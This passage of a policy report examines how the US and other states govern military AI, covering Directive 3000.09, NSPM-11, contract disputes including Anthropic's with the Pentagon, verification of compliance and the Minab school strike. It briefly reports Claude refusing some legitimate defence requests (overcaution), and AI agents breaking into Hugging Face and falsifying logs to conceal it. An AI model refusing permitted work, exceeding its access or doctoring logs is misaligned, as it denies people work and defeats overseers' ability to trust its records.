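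Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal, is not part of the 2024 statement or the planned incident channel. The nuclear dialogue that the three leaders promised in Shenzhen would be a good place to ask Russia for the same pledge. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could publish the Shenzhen understanding in matching English and Chinese texts. The texts could define "major military actions" and name the office in each capital that will answer an alert.

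## National laws, military directives and purchase contracts

Whatever Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen about human involvement in military decisions does not yet bind officers in either country. Officers follow orders and their own country's law, so an international commitment affects them only once their government writes it into a statute, a military directive or a purchase contract. This process is easiest to observe in the United States, because it publishes more of its military rules than other large powers do and because Congress and the courts argued over those rules for much of 2026.

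Even a treaty may need legislation before it takes effect in domestic law. In Britain, a ratified treaty changes domestic law only if Parliament passes an act. In the Netherlands, treaty provisions that are clear enough for a judge to apply take effect without further legislation. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty, and courts then apply it directly only if its terms do not depend on further legislation. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to review the death sentence of a Mexican citizen, although the International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States owed him a review. Congress had never made such rulings binding in American courts, and the justices found that a memorandum from the president could not do so.

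A US president can order the armed forces, unlike the state of Texas, to respect a commitment that no court would enforce. A later president can withdraw the order just as easily. On autonomous weapons, the United States will probably have only orders and directives for now, because its diplomats oppose negotiating binding rules (Le Poidevin, 2026, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*).

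### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Deputy Defence Secretary Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, and the department last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate". American officials read the phrase flexibly, so a person need not control the weapon by hand if people have made the important judgements beforehand.

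The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* sorts weapons by what the operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon chooses targets itself while a person watches and can stop it. Other autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without that supervision.

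A weapon that chooses its own targets normally needs approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, with the under secretary for research at the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. Before development, the weapon's sponsors must show that:

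- its design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement
- it will complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intends, or else stop or ask for new instructions
- its design makes failures unlikely and limits the damage they do, including after hacking or a lost connection
- they have a plan for testing it in realistic conditions
- lawyers have made a preliminary review.

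Before fielding, the sponsors need the test results, trained operators, clear procedures and a full legal review.

Semi-autonomous weapons, which include ordinary homing missiles and the last-mile drones common in Ukraine, do not need the senior review. Neither do supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or a base against attacks too fast or too numerous for a person to approve each shot.

An American version of the Zaporizhzhia drone would be a borderline case. The manufacturer could argue that the operators had selected a specific group of targets by choosing the petrol station, which would make the drone semi-autonomous and exempt it from the review. Critics would reply that nobody had identified the propane tanks there, only a type of object that the software might find.

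Senior officials can waive the Pentagon directive's review in cases of urgent military need (Human Rights Watch, 2023), but the waiver does not extend to legal review. The directive does not cover early scientific research or ban any weapon outright. Breaking Defense quoted Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy in 2023, as saying, "The directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system."

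Outsiders cannot tell how much the review has achieved, because they have no list of the weapons that officials approved, rejected or exempted. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed a review. After the 2023 update an official said that reviews had started, but the department would not discuss particular weapons (DefenseScoop, 2023). A critic can take the lack of reviews by 2019 as evidence that the process catches almost nothing. A defender can answer that the process is working, because engineers who want to avoid a review by three senior officials will keep an operator in the design.

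### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The department's own rules had required a new version only every ten years. The update must fit the memorandum's general policy, which calls for faster adoption of AI and requires systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

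The 90 days ended on 3 September, while the experts in Geneva were negotiating their final report. The government had not published a new directive by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that draws on the Washington Post. No new version was public in early December either, so outsiders can read only the 2023 text and cannot tell what has changed, if anything. Congress may learn first, because a 2023 statute requires the secretary to notify its defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive.

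Other documents from 2026 suggest that the department wants looser rules. In April it revised its doctrine on choosing targets without announcing the change. The new text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that future wars may require completely autonomous systems, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In the same article, a Pentagon official says that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing the present, so this does not necessarily contradict the doctrine, which describes a possible future. In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also set a ten-day target for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons, as ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports.

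Some of the advice on the rewrite would widen the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, picks targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring a tool like Maven much closer to review under the directive, at least if the tool did more than make suggestions. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, worries about haste. In a June letter, Gallego (2026) asked how the rewrite would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops by mistake. He added that an adversary might deliberately trigger such an accident so that a host country would restrict American use of its bases or airspace.

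In a less noticed change, NSPM-11 immediately rescinded a memorandum that President Biden had signed in October 2024, along with "associated guidance". That guidance appears to include a ban on using AI to remove people from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made the same commitment in nearly the same words. The Trump administration may have restored the ban in replacement guidance or in the memorandum's classified annex, but the public cannot check.

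### What a secretary can change alone

The fate of the 2024 guidance shows the main weakness of executive rules. A directive binds the armed forces and the department's staff while it is in force, and officers can lose their careers for ignoring it. But the secretary can rewrite it, make exceptions to it or withdraw it without asking anyone except the president. A statute needs majorities in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house if the president vetoes it, and only another statute can repeal it.

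Laws and directives differ less in court. A citizen who suspects that the Pentagon has skipped a weapons review can rarely sue under either, because American judges require a plaintiff to have suffered a personal injury and are reluctant to second-guess military decisions. Congress has to enforce such laws itself, through hearings, confirmation votes and, above all, its control of funding. A ban works best when Congress writes it as a limit on spending, because an official who knowingly violates that limit can face prosecution.

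Memos have even less force than directives. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six tenets for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring of systems after deployment. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on how ten AI projects were applying them. Four of the ten officials it surveyed said their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that the tenets were understood to be important but came from a memo, which lacks the standing of a department instruction.

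The survey covered ten of more than 300 AI projects, some of them at an early stage, so the proportions mean little. The staffing figures are more informative. The office that teaches these tenets had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled three of the posts by February 2026. A new binding instruction would change little without staff to explain it.

A statute can also depend on a directive. Section 1061 of the U.S. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, which is in force, requires the department to notify Congress of waivers under Directive 3000.09. The duty to notify is law, but the secretary still decides which weapons need a review. If the new directive exempted more weapons, officials would need fewer waivers and Congress would receive fewer notices, without anyone breaking the statute. Congress could close this gap by tying the duty to the directive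 as it stood on a particular date.

The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters for drones and robots across the armed forces, shows roughly where executive power ends. The president can create the command under existing law, although its four-star commander needs Senate confirmation. Giving it its own budget and buying powers may require legislation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. An internal memo of 30 November sets October 2027 as the target for the command to begin operating. If Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo, as quoted in Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command can therefore start fielding weapons in large numbers before Congress has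 settled the rules for them.

### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, and members use it to enact military measures that would never pass on their own. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal 2027 on 10 June, five days after NSPM-11. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) gives the fullest account of the draft.

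The draft would write the existing review process and the requirement for appropriate human judgement into law. Autonomous weapons would need human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, and enough data for the people monitoring them. They would also have to record how they selected targets. The department would set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

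Some of these requirements are stricter than anything in the Geneva text. Under the December 2025 Geneva draft, a drone without a radio link could comply if it had a self-destruct timer. The Senate text might accept the timer as a way to end an attack, but a drone that nobody can contact does not seem to allow manual control. If the provision survives and the Pentagon reads it strictly, American forces could not field the kind of jam-proof drone that Russia fired at Zaporizhzhia. The same committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, so the department would probably press for a looser reading.

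NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill still does not explain what human judgement involves. The bill lists features that the machine must have, but does not specify how long an officer must spend on a target or what evidence the officer must see, so a commander could have a working stop button but no time to use it.

The draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This ban is about as narrow as the American and Chinese statement in Lima in 2024, and it does not cover the use of AI for warning or advice. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, but the committee did not adopt it.

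Most of the committee's text comes from a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into the draft. It also includes substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly's proposals are unlikely to pass as a separate law in a Republican Congress, but much of their content could pass as part of the defence bill. The committee's text is less specific than other Democratic proposals about protecting Americans from surveillance.

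None of this is law yet. In October the National Law Review described the final bill as unsettled, and the Pentagon's memo of 30 November still treated legislation on the new command as uncertain. Negotiators from the two houses usually finish the act in December and often drop provisions that only one house passed. Budget cuts could weaken even the provisions that survive. The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to confirm that the weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts, but the department has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

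### Contracts as rules

A defence ministry can write its rules into contracts without waiting for legislation. A contract usually sets requirements for the supplier, such as keeping test records or reporting faults, and the supplier has to pass these terms on to its subcontractors. A software company can also restrict the buyer through its licence terms. If either side breaks the terms, the other can claim damages or end the contract, and a court can hear the dispute.

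Contracts have weaknesses that treaties and statutes do not. Only the parties can enforce them, their terms are often secret, and the parties can change them whenever both agree. The American government can also end almost any contract "for convenience", even if the supplier has done nothing wrong, as long as it pays for the work so far. If the supplier fails to perform, the government can terminate "for default" and charge the supplier for the cost of replacing it.

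Standard clauses in procurement regulations last longer than a single contract, because the government normally has to publish proposed changes and invite comments. A supplier that dislikes a standard clause can do little except refuse the work.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic became a major test in the United States of how far a supplier can restrict military AI. Anthropic had supplied the Pentagon with a version of its AI model, Claude, for national security work. The contract terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In January the Pentagon adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. It asked Anthropic to drop the two limits, and the company refused.

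In February Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. In March the government formally declared the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The declarations let the government stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products on government work. Congress had passed such laws mainly to guard against foreign sabotage.

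Anthropic argued that the best current AI models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without human involvement, and that large-scale AI surveillance threatens privacy. It had stated its limits openly, and the Pentagon could have bought from another company.

The Pentagon argued that commanders need to know a lawful order will work. *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an account of the appeal in the conservative outlet PJ Media, reports that Claude had refused some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence. Anthropic later fixed these problems. There is also a democratic argument, since voters can remove a president who uses weapons badly but not a software company's board.

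That argument would be stronger if the law set more limits. A contract that allows "any lawful use" restricts the Pentagon only as far as the law does, and American law on autonomous weapons adds little to the general law of war. The directive bans no weapon, and the secretary can rewrite it. Anthropic was in effect using a contract to supply a rule that Congress had not made. A company is a poor choice to write such a rule, but the obvious remedy is for Congress to write it.

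The two statutes led to opposite results. The first applies to adversaries who might sabotage or maliciously subvert government systems. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the government had misused the statute and had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She found that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of the company, as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

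The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers "any person" who could deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision under that act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the national security version after deployment, but the majority found it sufficient that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

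Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" to cover a supplier that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly. Her reading has a practical advantage, since almost every software company trains or updates its own product. If that ability is enough to create a risk, the secretary could exclude nearly any supplier that disagreed with him about terms. But a ministry that had to keep using software it distrusted until it could prove bad faith would also be in a poor position, especially during a war.

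On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). He based this on the court's reversal of three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018, which is limited evidence for a forecast.

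Both rulings stand for now. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar its contractors from using it in defence work, but the appeals ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. Neither court decided whether AI should choose targets.

A single supplier's refusal could not have settled that question, because the Pentagon needs only one company that does not insist on the same limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six companies could each provide a suitable model and each has an 80 per cent chance of insisting on the limit. If they decide independently, the chance that all six insist is 0.8^6, or about 26 per cent. Real companies also watch each other, and after March every competitor knew what might happen to a company that refused.

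NSPM-11 turned the Pentagon's position in the dispute into policy for all national security agencies. They must ensure, through contract clauses "or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Where the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions for up to a year, but must report each to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

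The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording is less direct, and a company might argue that a usage limit in a signed contract does not block or degrade anything. But it would have to make that argument to the agency that decides whether to renew the contract.

Part of the rule is sensible, because no army should depend on a tool that a company can switch off in the middle of a battle. Allied governments that buy American software worry that Washington could do the same to them. The approval requirement is riskier. If a supplier discovers that its model misidentifies ambulances, it will need permission before it can send a correction, so agencies should agree in advance how quickly they will approve urgent safety fixes.

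Governments could use the same buying power to demand more caution. A ministry could write the A Coruña recommendations on testing, record-keeping and incident reports into its purchase contracts, which would bind its suppliers without a treaty or a statute. The contracts would bind the ministry itself only if it made a promise in return, such as not using a system outside its tested conditions.

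### Europe, Britain, NATO and China

Other governments combine these instruments differently. The table compares them with the American ones.

| Instrument | Whom it binds on military AI | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | US forces and defence staff | The defence secretary |
| NSPM-11 | US defence and intelligence agencies | The president |
| US defence act, once passed | The defence secretary too | Congress, normally with the president |
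| Purchase contract | Buyer and supplier | Both together; the US government can end it alone |
| EU AI Act | Nobody, for purely military systems | EU governments and the European Parliament |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Nobody, for national defence | Each state, by leaving it |
| European Defence Fund condition | Projects that take the fund's money | EU governments and the European Parliament |
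| British defence AI rules | British forces and defence staff | The Ministry of Defence |
| NATO principles | Nobody legally | All members together |
| Chinese military regulations | Chinese forces | The Central Military Commission |

The EU's AI Act of 2024, the most detailed binding law on AI, excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. It excludes them because the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. If an army passes a surveillance system on to the police, however, the Act applies to the police use. A company that sells the same recognition software to farmers and soldiers also has to comply for its sales to farmers.

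The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened the first binding international convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention does not cover national defence. For other national security work, parties need not apply it but must still respect international law, including human rights law. These broad exclusions made it easier for states such as the United States and Israel to sign.

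The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint weapons research, comes closer to a binding limit. Its 2021 regulation denies money to projects that develop lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over decisions to select and engage people. Research on defences against such weapons can still qualify. The condition is law, and a company that breaks it loses its grant. But it covers only the fund's own grants and only weapons that target people, so a drone that hunts tanks by itself could receive funding, and a member state could pay for a forbidden project from its own budget. The regulation runs with the EU's budget until the end of 2027, so governments will have to adopt the condition again for any later fund.

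Britain relies on policy to govern military AI. In 2022 its Ministry of Defence published ethical principles for AI and said that Britain did not have fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. In November 2024 it added an internal rulebook, Joint Service Publication 936, which makes named senior officers responsible for AI in each part of the ministry and requires staff to assess and record ethical risks. These rules have roughly the same standing as Directive 3000.09, in that staff must follow them but the ministry can change them without a vote in Parliament.

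In 2021, NATO's members agreed on six principles for the use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The principles are not legally binding on members, but NATO can apply them when its own agencies buy software, and they give members whose forces fight together a shared basis for using AI.

The United States accepted explainability, traceability and reliability in NATO's list, but in September 2026 it was among the states pressing for weaker wording in Geneva, where the final report lost all three. These positions are less inconsistent than they look, because American diplomats objected in Geneva to mixing law with policy, and NATO's list is openly policy. But Directive 3000.09 has provisions much like those that disappeared from the UN text, as the Xinhua report notes. If the rewritten directive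 dropped them too, it would be hard to believe that the objection was only about legal form.

China has published positions on military AI but no equivalent of Directive 3000.09. It says that autonomous weapons need meaningful human control, and in 2021 it called on states to be prudent about military AI. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services that companies offer to the public, not the armed forces' systems. Military regulations come from the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, and can stay secret. Xi could therefore make a promise binding on the Chinese army faster than Trump could make one binding on the American army through Congress. But an American planner cannot tell whether Chinese commanders have strict orders about autonomous weapons or none at all. Publishing even the main duties of such a regulation would strengthen the Shenzhen understanding more than another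 joint statement would.

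## Checking compliance and assigning responsibility

An American planner could learn from a published order what Chinese commanders are supposed to do, but not whether they do it. Compliance is unusually hard to check for military AI because the feature that matters is often software that nobody outside the military can see. Governments therefore depend heavily on evidence found after a strike. The most important case so far is the American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. AI had some part in the planning, and the United States has still not published its findings.

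### Why inspectors can measure missiles but not autonomy

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. The banned Soviet SS-20 looked much like the permitted SS-25 when both were in their launch canisters. But the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons outside the closed canister. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with AI, which has no physical measurement that trained experts can check against an objective standard.

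Two drones can have identical hardware even if only one has software that chooses its own targets. If an army updated its drones' software every week and inspectors visited four times a year, even perfect inspections would cover only four of that year's 52 versions.

Cryptographic hashes would help a little. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. By comparing hashes, inspectors could confirm that every drone on a base ran the same program without reading its code. To learn what the program could do, they would still have to study the code or test the drone, which brings back the trade-off that makes states refuse inspections.

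As early as 2013, Gubrud and Altmann's *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* called it "virtually impossible" to verify that software has no autonomous option, although they were writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who favour a ban. They noted that turning a remotely controlled weapon into an autonomous one might take only a software switch.

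Work on verifying AI agreements has mostly turned to hardware, because software spreads easily and evades monitoring, according to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that if states prepare, they could verify limits on AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips about as well as they verified nuclear agreements. This is encouraging for rules on the largest AI models, but it does little to help verify rules on drones, which can find targets with a cheap consumer computer.

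### Legal reviews

A state's own lawyers review whether a new weapon is lawful, usually with technical advice. Other governments normally see none of this review, which protects the state's secrets but means a rival can't use the review to confirm that the weapon is lawful.

About ten years ago, SIPRI reported that fewer than 20 states were known to have a formal weapons review procedure, though others may have set one up since. Additional Protocol I, which contains the duty to review weapons, has more than 170 parties, so most of them had no known procedure. The treaty also gives no concrete guidance on how to organise a review (SIPRI 2017).

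To encourage more states to carry out weapon reviews, SIPRI sent governments a questionnaire and published the procedures of New Zealand, the United States and seven European countries. The entries describe who conducts the review, how the state interprets its legal obligations and what methods it uses. This kind of voluntary exchange reveals almost nothing about particular weapons and can save money. Boulanin argues in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* that the technical demands and financial cost of assessing autonomous weapons give states a strong reason to share their methods.

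Describing a review procedure does not show that the lawyers ever rejected a weapon. States could make the exchange more informative, at little risk, by publishing how many weapons they reviewed each year and how many they restricted or refused. They could also state which software updates trigger a new review.

Legal reviews of weapons can also miss AI used in targeting. The missile that hit the school in Minab was a Tomahawk, which the US Navy has used for decades. A lawyer reviewing it would have found an accurate weapon that commanders can use lawfully. The AI was in the planning system that helped staff decide where to send such missiles. Article 36 covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", and a state could reasonably read this to include targeting software, but it doesn't have to.

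### Test records

Testers check how often a system makes mistakes and under what conditions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose that governments agree on common standards for AI weapons, including standards for performance when conditions change, while each government runs the tests with its own staff. A voluntary consortium would revise the standards and could coordinate audits. The researchers argue that this arrangement would not require states to disclose sensitive details.

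A state can probably publish its test methods safely, but not its results. If a drone identifies tanks correctly in 98 per cent of trials in open country and 70 per cent in snow, an enemy who learns this will wait for snow. The state could instead keep the results secret and give an outside body only their hash, a short code computed from the data. If it rewrote the results after an accident, they would no longer match the hash.

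The amount of testing is a more basic problem. To be 95 per cent confident that a system makes fewer than one error in 100 attempts, testers need 299 attempts in a row without an error, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. Testing separately in forest, desert, city and snow takes about 1,200 attempts. If engineers then retrain the model, the old results may no longer apply. The American directive on autonomous weapons calls for a new review after updates, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that it does not define which updates are substantial enough to require one.

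Honest testers can also get misleading results. Engineers who repeatedly adjust a system until it passes at one test range may fit it to that range and make it perform worse elsewhere, even in places covered by its original training data. Each test record should at least include the hash of the exact software version, so that investigators who recover a drone from a strike site could check whether it was running the version that passed.

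### Engagement logs

Since nobody can prove that a weapon has no autonomous mode, Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking afterwards whether a person had controlled a particular attack. Their scheme covers remotely operated weapons and has five steps:

1. The operator's console saves a record of the moments before the attack. It includes the video the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.
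2. A sealed device on the console, the "glass box", calculates a hash of this record and stores it with the time. The name reflects the fact that its design is public.
3. The console sends the hash to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fired.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes from time to time. The state keeps the records.
5. If there is good evidence of an illegal attack, the organisation asks the state for the record and checks it against the hash.

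The command must come before the shot, and the hash on the weapon must match the one on the console. The organisation would hold only strings of meaningless characters, so anyone who stole its database would learn nothing useful. The state would reveal details of an attack only when investigators asked for them.

The design is clever, and a military could use most of it today for its own purposes, but it has several weaknesses as a way to check on rivals. Step 3 needs a radio link, and armies use autonomy most when jamming has cut the link. A one-way drone usually destroys its glass box. The logs work less well for a weapon whose user chooses an area and a type of target an hour ahead. They would show what the user chose and when, but lawyers would still have to argue about whether that was enough.

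A hash proves that nobody has changed a record since the device sealed it, but the record may have been false to begin with. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 falsified logs to hide what they had done, so the logging device has to be one that the software it monitors cannot access. A video of an officer pressing a button shows how many seconds the officer took, but it does not show that the officer thought about the target.

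Investigators would also need to decide whether a missing record is evidence of a violation. Suppose a state makes 2 per cent of its attacks illegally, without a human decision, and investigators ask for the records of 100 attacks chosen at random from sites they can examine. The chance that the sample includes at least one illegal attack is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent. But if fire, jamming and faults destroy 3 per cent of every state's records, investigators would expect about three missing records from an honest state and about five from a state that also withholds the records of its illegal attacks, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

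States might not request inspections even when a treaty entitles them to. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its parties demand an inspection of a suspicious site, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a 2021 review which found that none had ever taken place.

Zero-knowledge proofs might strengthen the logs. Such a proof can convince an outsider that a particular program produced a particular result without revealing the program. An army could use one to show that a drone's declared software, rather than a secret version, had chosen a target. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, researchers needed 803 seconds on a powerful chip to prove a single run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. That is far too slow for use in flight, but a drone's recognition model is much smaller, and the army could generate the proof later from saved data. The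 proof would still not show that the saved camera image was genuine.

In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that logs, inspections and ordinary intelligence would together make cheating too risky for "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". They also expected that developing powerful autonomous weapons would take large tests that a state could hardly hide. Both arguments are weaker now because weapons that keep working when jammed have real benefits in Ukraine, and both armies there test new software in combat.

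### Conduct that others can see

Without access to a weapon's software, outsiders can still check limits on what it does, mainly where it operates, how long it searches and what it attacks. These outsiders include the opposing army, satellite companies, journalists and UN investigators. The state using the weapon reveals few secrets because the evidence is already outside its control.

Limits on where weapons operate are the easiest to observe. If two states agreed to keep armed autonomous drones at least 20 km from a border, radar operators could see a drone inside the zone but not whether a person was flying it. A limit on all armed drones would be easier to check, but armies would then have to keep remotely piloted ones out of the zone as well, and would ask for more in return.

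The duration of a search is harder to check, since outsiders rarely know when a drone took off. But they can often estimate the longest it could have flown, because a drone whose battery lasts 20 minutes cannot search for an hour. A limit on endurance would therefore be easier to check than a limit on how long the user lets the weapon search.

Investigators can check compliance with limits on target type by looking at what a weapon hit. One strike proves little, because a drone that hits a bus may have been aiming at the tank beside it, but a pattern over many strikes is more convincing. Such patterns would be easier to interpret under a rule allowing autonomous attacks only on objects such as tanks and radars than under one that depends on how the enemy was using a building that day.

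Wreckage can sometimes show whether a weapon complied with a rule. Ukrainian investigators could reconstruct the Zaporizhzhia attack because the drone's computer was unencrypted, but later models may be encrypted. Encryption cannot hide a missing part, however, and the lack of an antenna showed that nobody could have confirmed the target in flight or called the drone off. If a rule required a working control link on any weapon that searches over land, wreckage without one would be physical evidence of a violation. An army could get around the rule by fitting a receiver and switching it off, which investigators might find hard to prove.

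### What happened in Minab

National investigations are the oldest way of checking conduct in war. The armed force involved normally investigates itself, with full access to its own secrets, and decides what to publish. The experts' report on autonomous weapons also relies on this method and says that states must have internal procedures for investigating incidents. Minab shows how important it can be for the state to publish the result.

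At least one missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school on the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. UN investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to Shalev's newsletter *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). Other counts range from 156 to at least 175. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. A wall had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016, and the school had its own website, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026).

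The evidence that the missile was American is also strong. Shalev reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The administration has not formally accepted responsibility.

American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Cooper has said that people made the final decisions on what to attack.

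Most of what the public knows about the cause of the Minab school strike comes from anonymous officials. They told Bloomberg that intelligence databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

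Some staff at Central Command also relied too heavily on AI and expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which draws on the same reporting. The officials also blamed the shortage of time caused by the order for an overwhelming first assault, and cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians.

Other officials play down the role of AI. Those who spoke to The New York Times (2026) in March thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause and described a common human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gives a similar account. The conflicting reports can be reconciled, because people could have entered bad data and then trusted the software to catch it. All of the officials may have had an interest in protecting an office or a programme.

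There is no public evidence that an AI system chose the school. It is unclear whether Maven suggested the site, whether software ranked it, or whether anyone looked at a recent photograph before approving the target. Military Times reports that Maven uses Anthropic's model Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes, while The New York Times says that Claude does not directly create targets. Neither report connects Claude to this strike. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it.

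Palantir denies responsibility, saying that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software was to blame, Hindustan Times reports. A source told Bloomberg that after the attack the company built tools to re-examine intelligence and flag inaccuracies that people may have missed. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, though it is not an admission of fault.

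Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to a US official quoted by Egypt Independent, who blamed the delay since then on failures that went back years. Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings in July. In September a Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on (NDTV, *US Strike On Iran School That Killed 150 May Be 'War Crime'*). A month later Bloomberg reported that the document had been nearly finished for months and that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were holding it back until after the midterm elections (cited in Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). The elections took place on 3 November, and by 26 November the Pentagon had still published nothing (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026).

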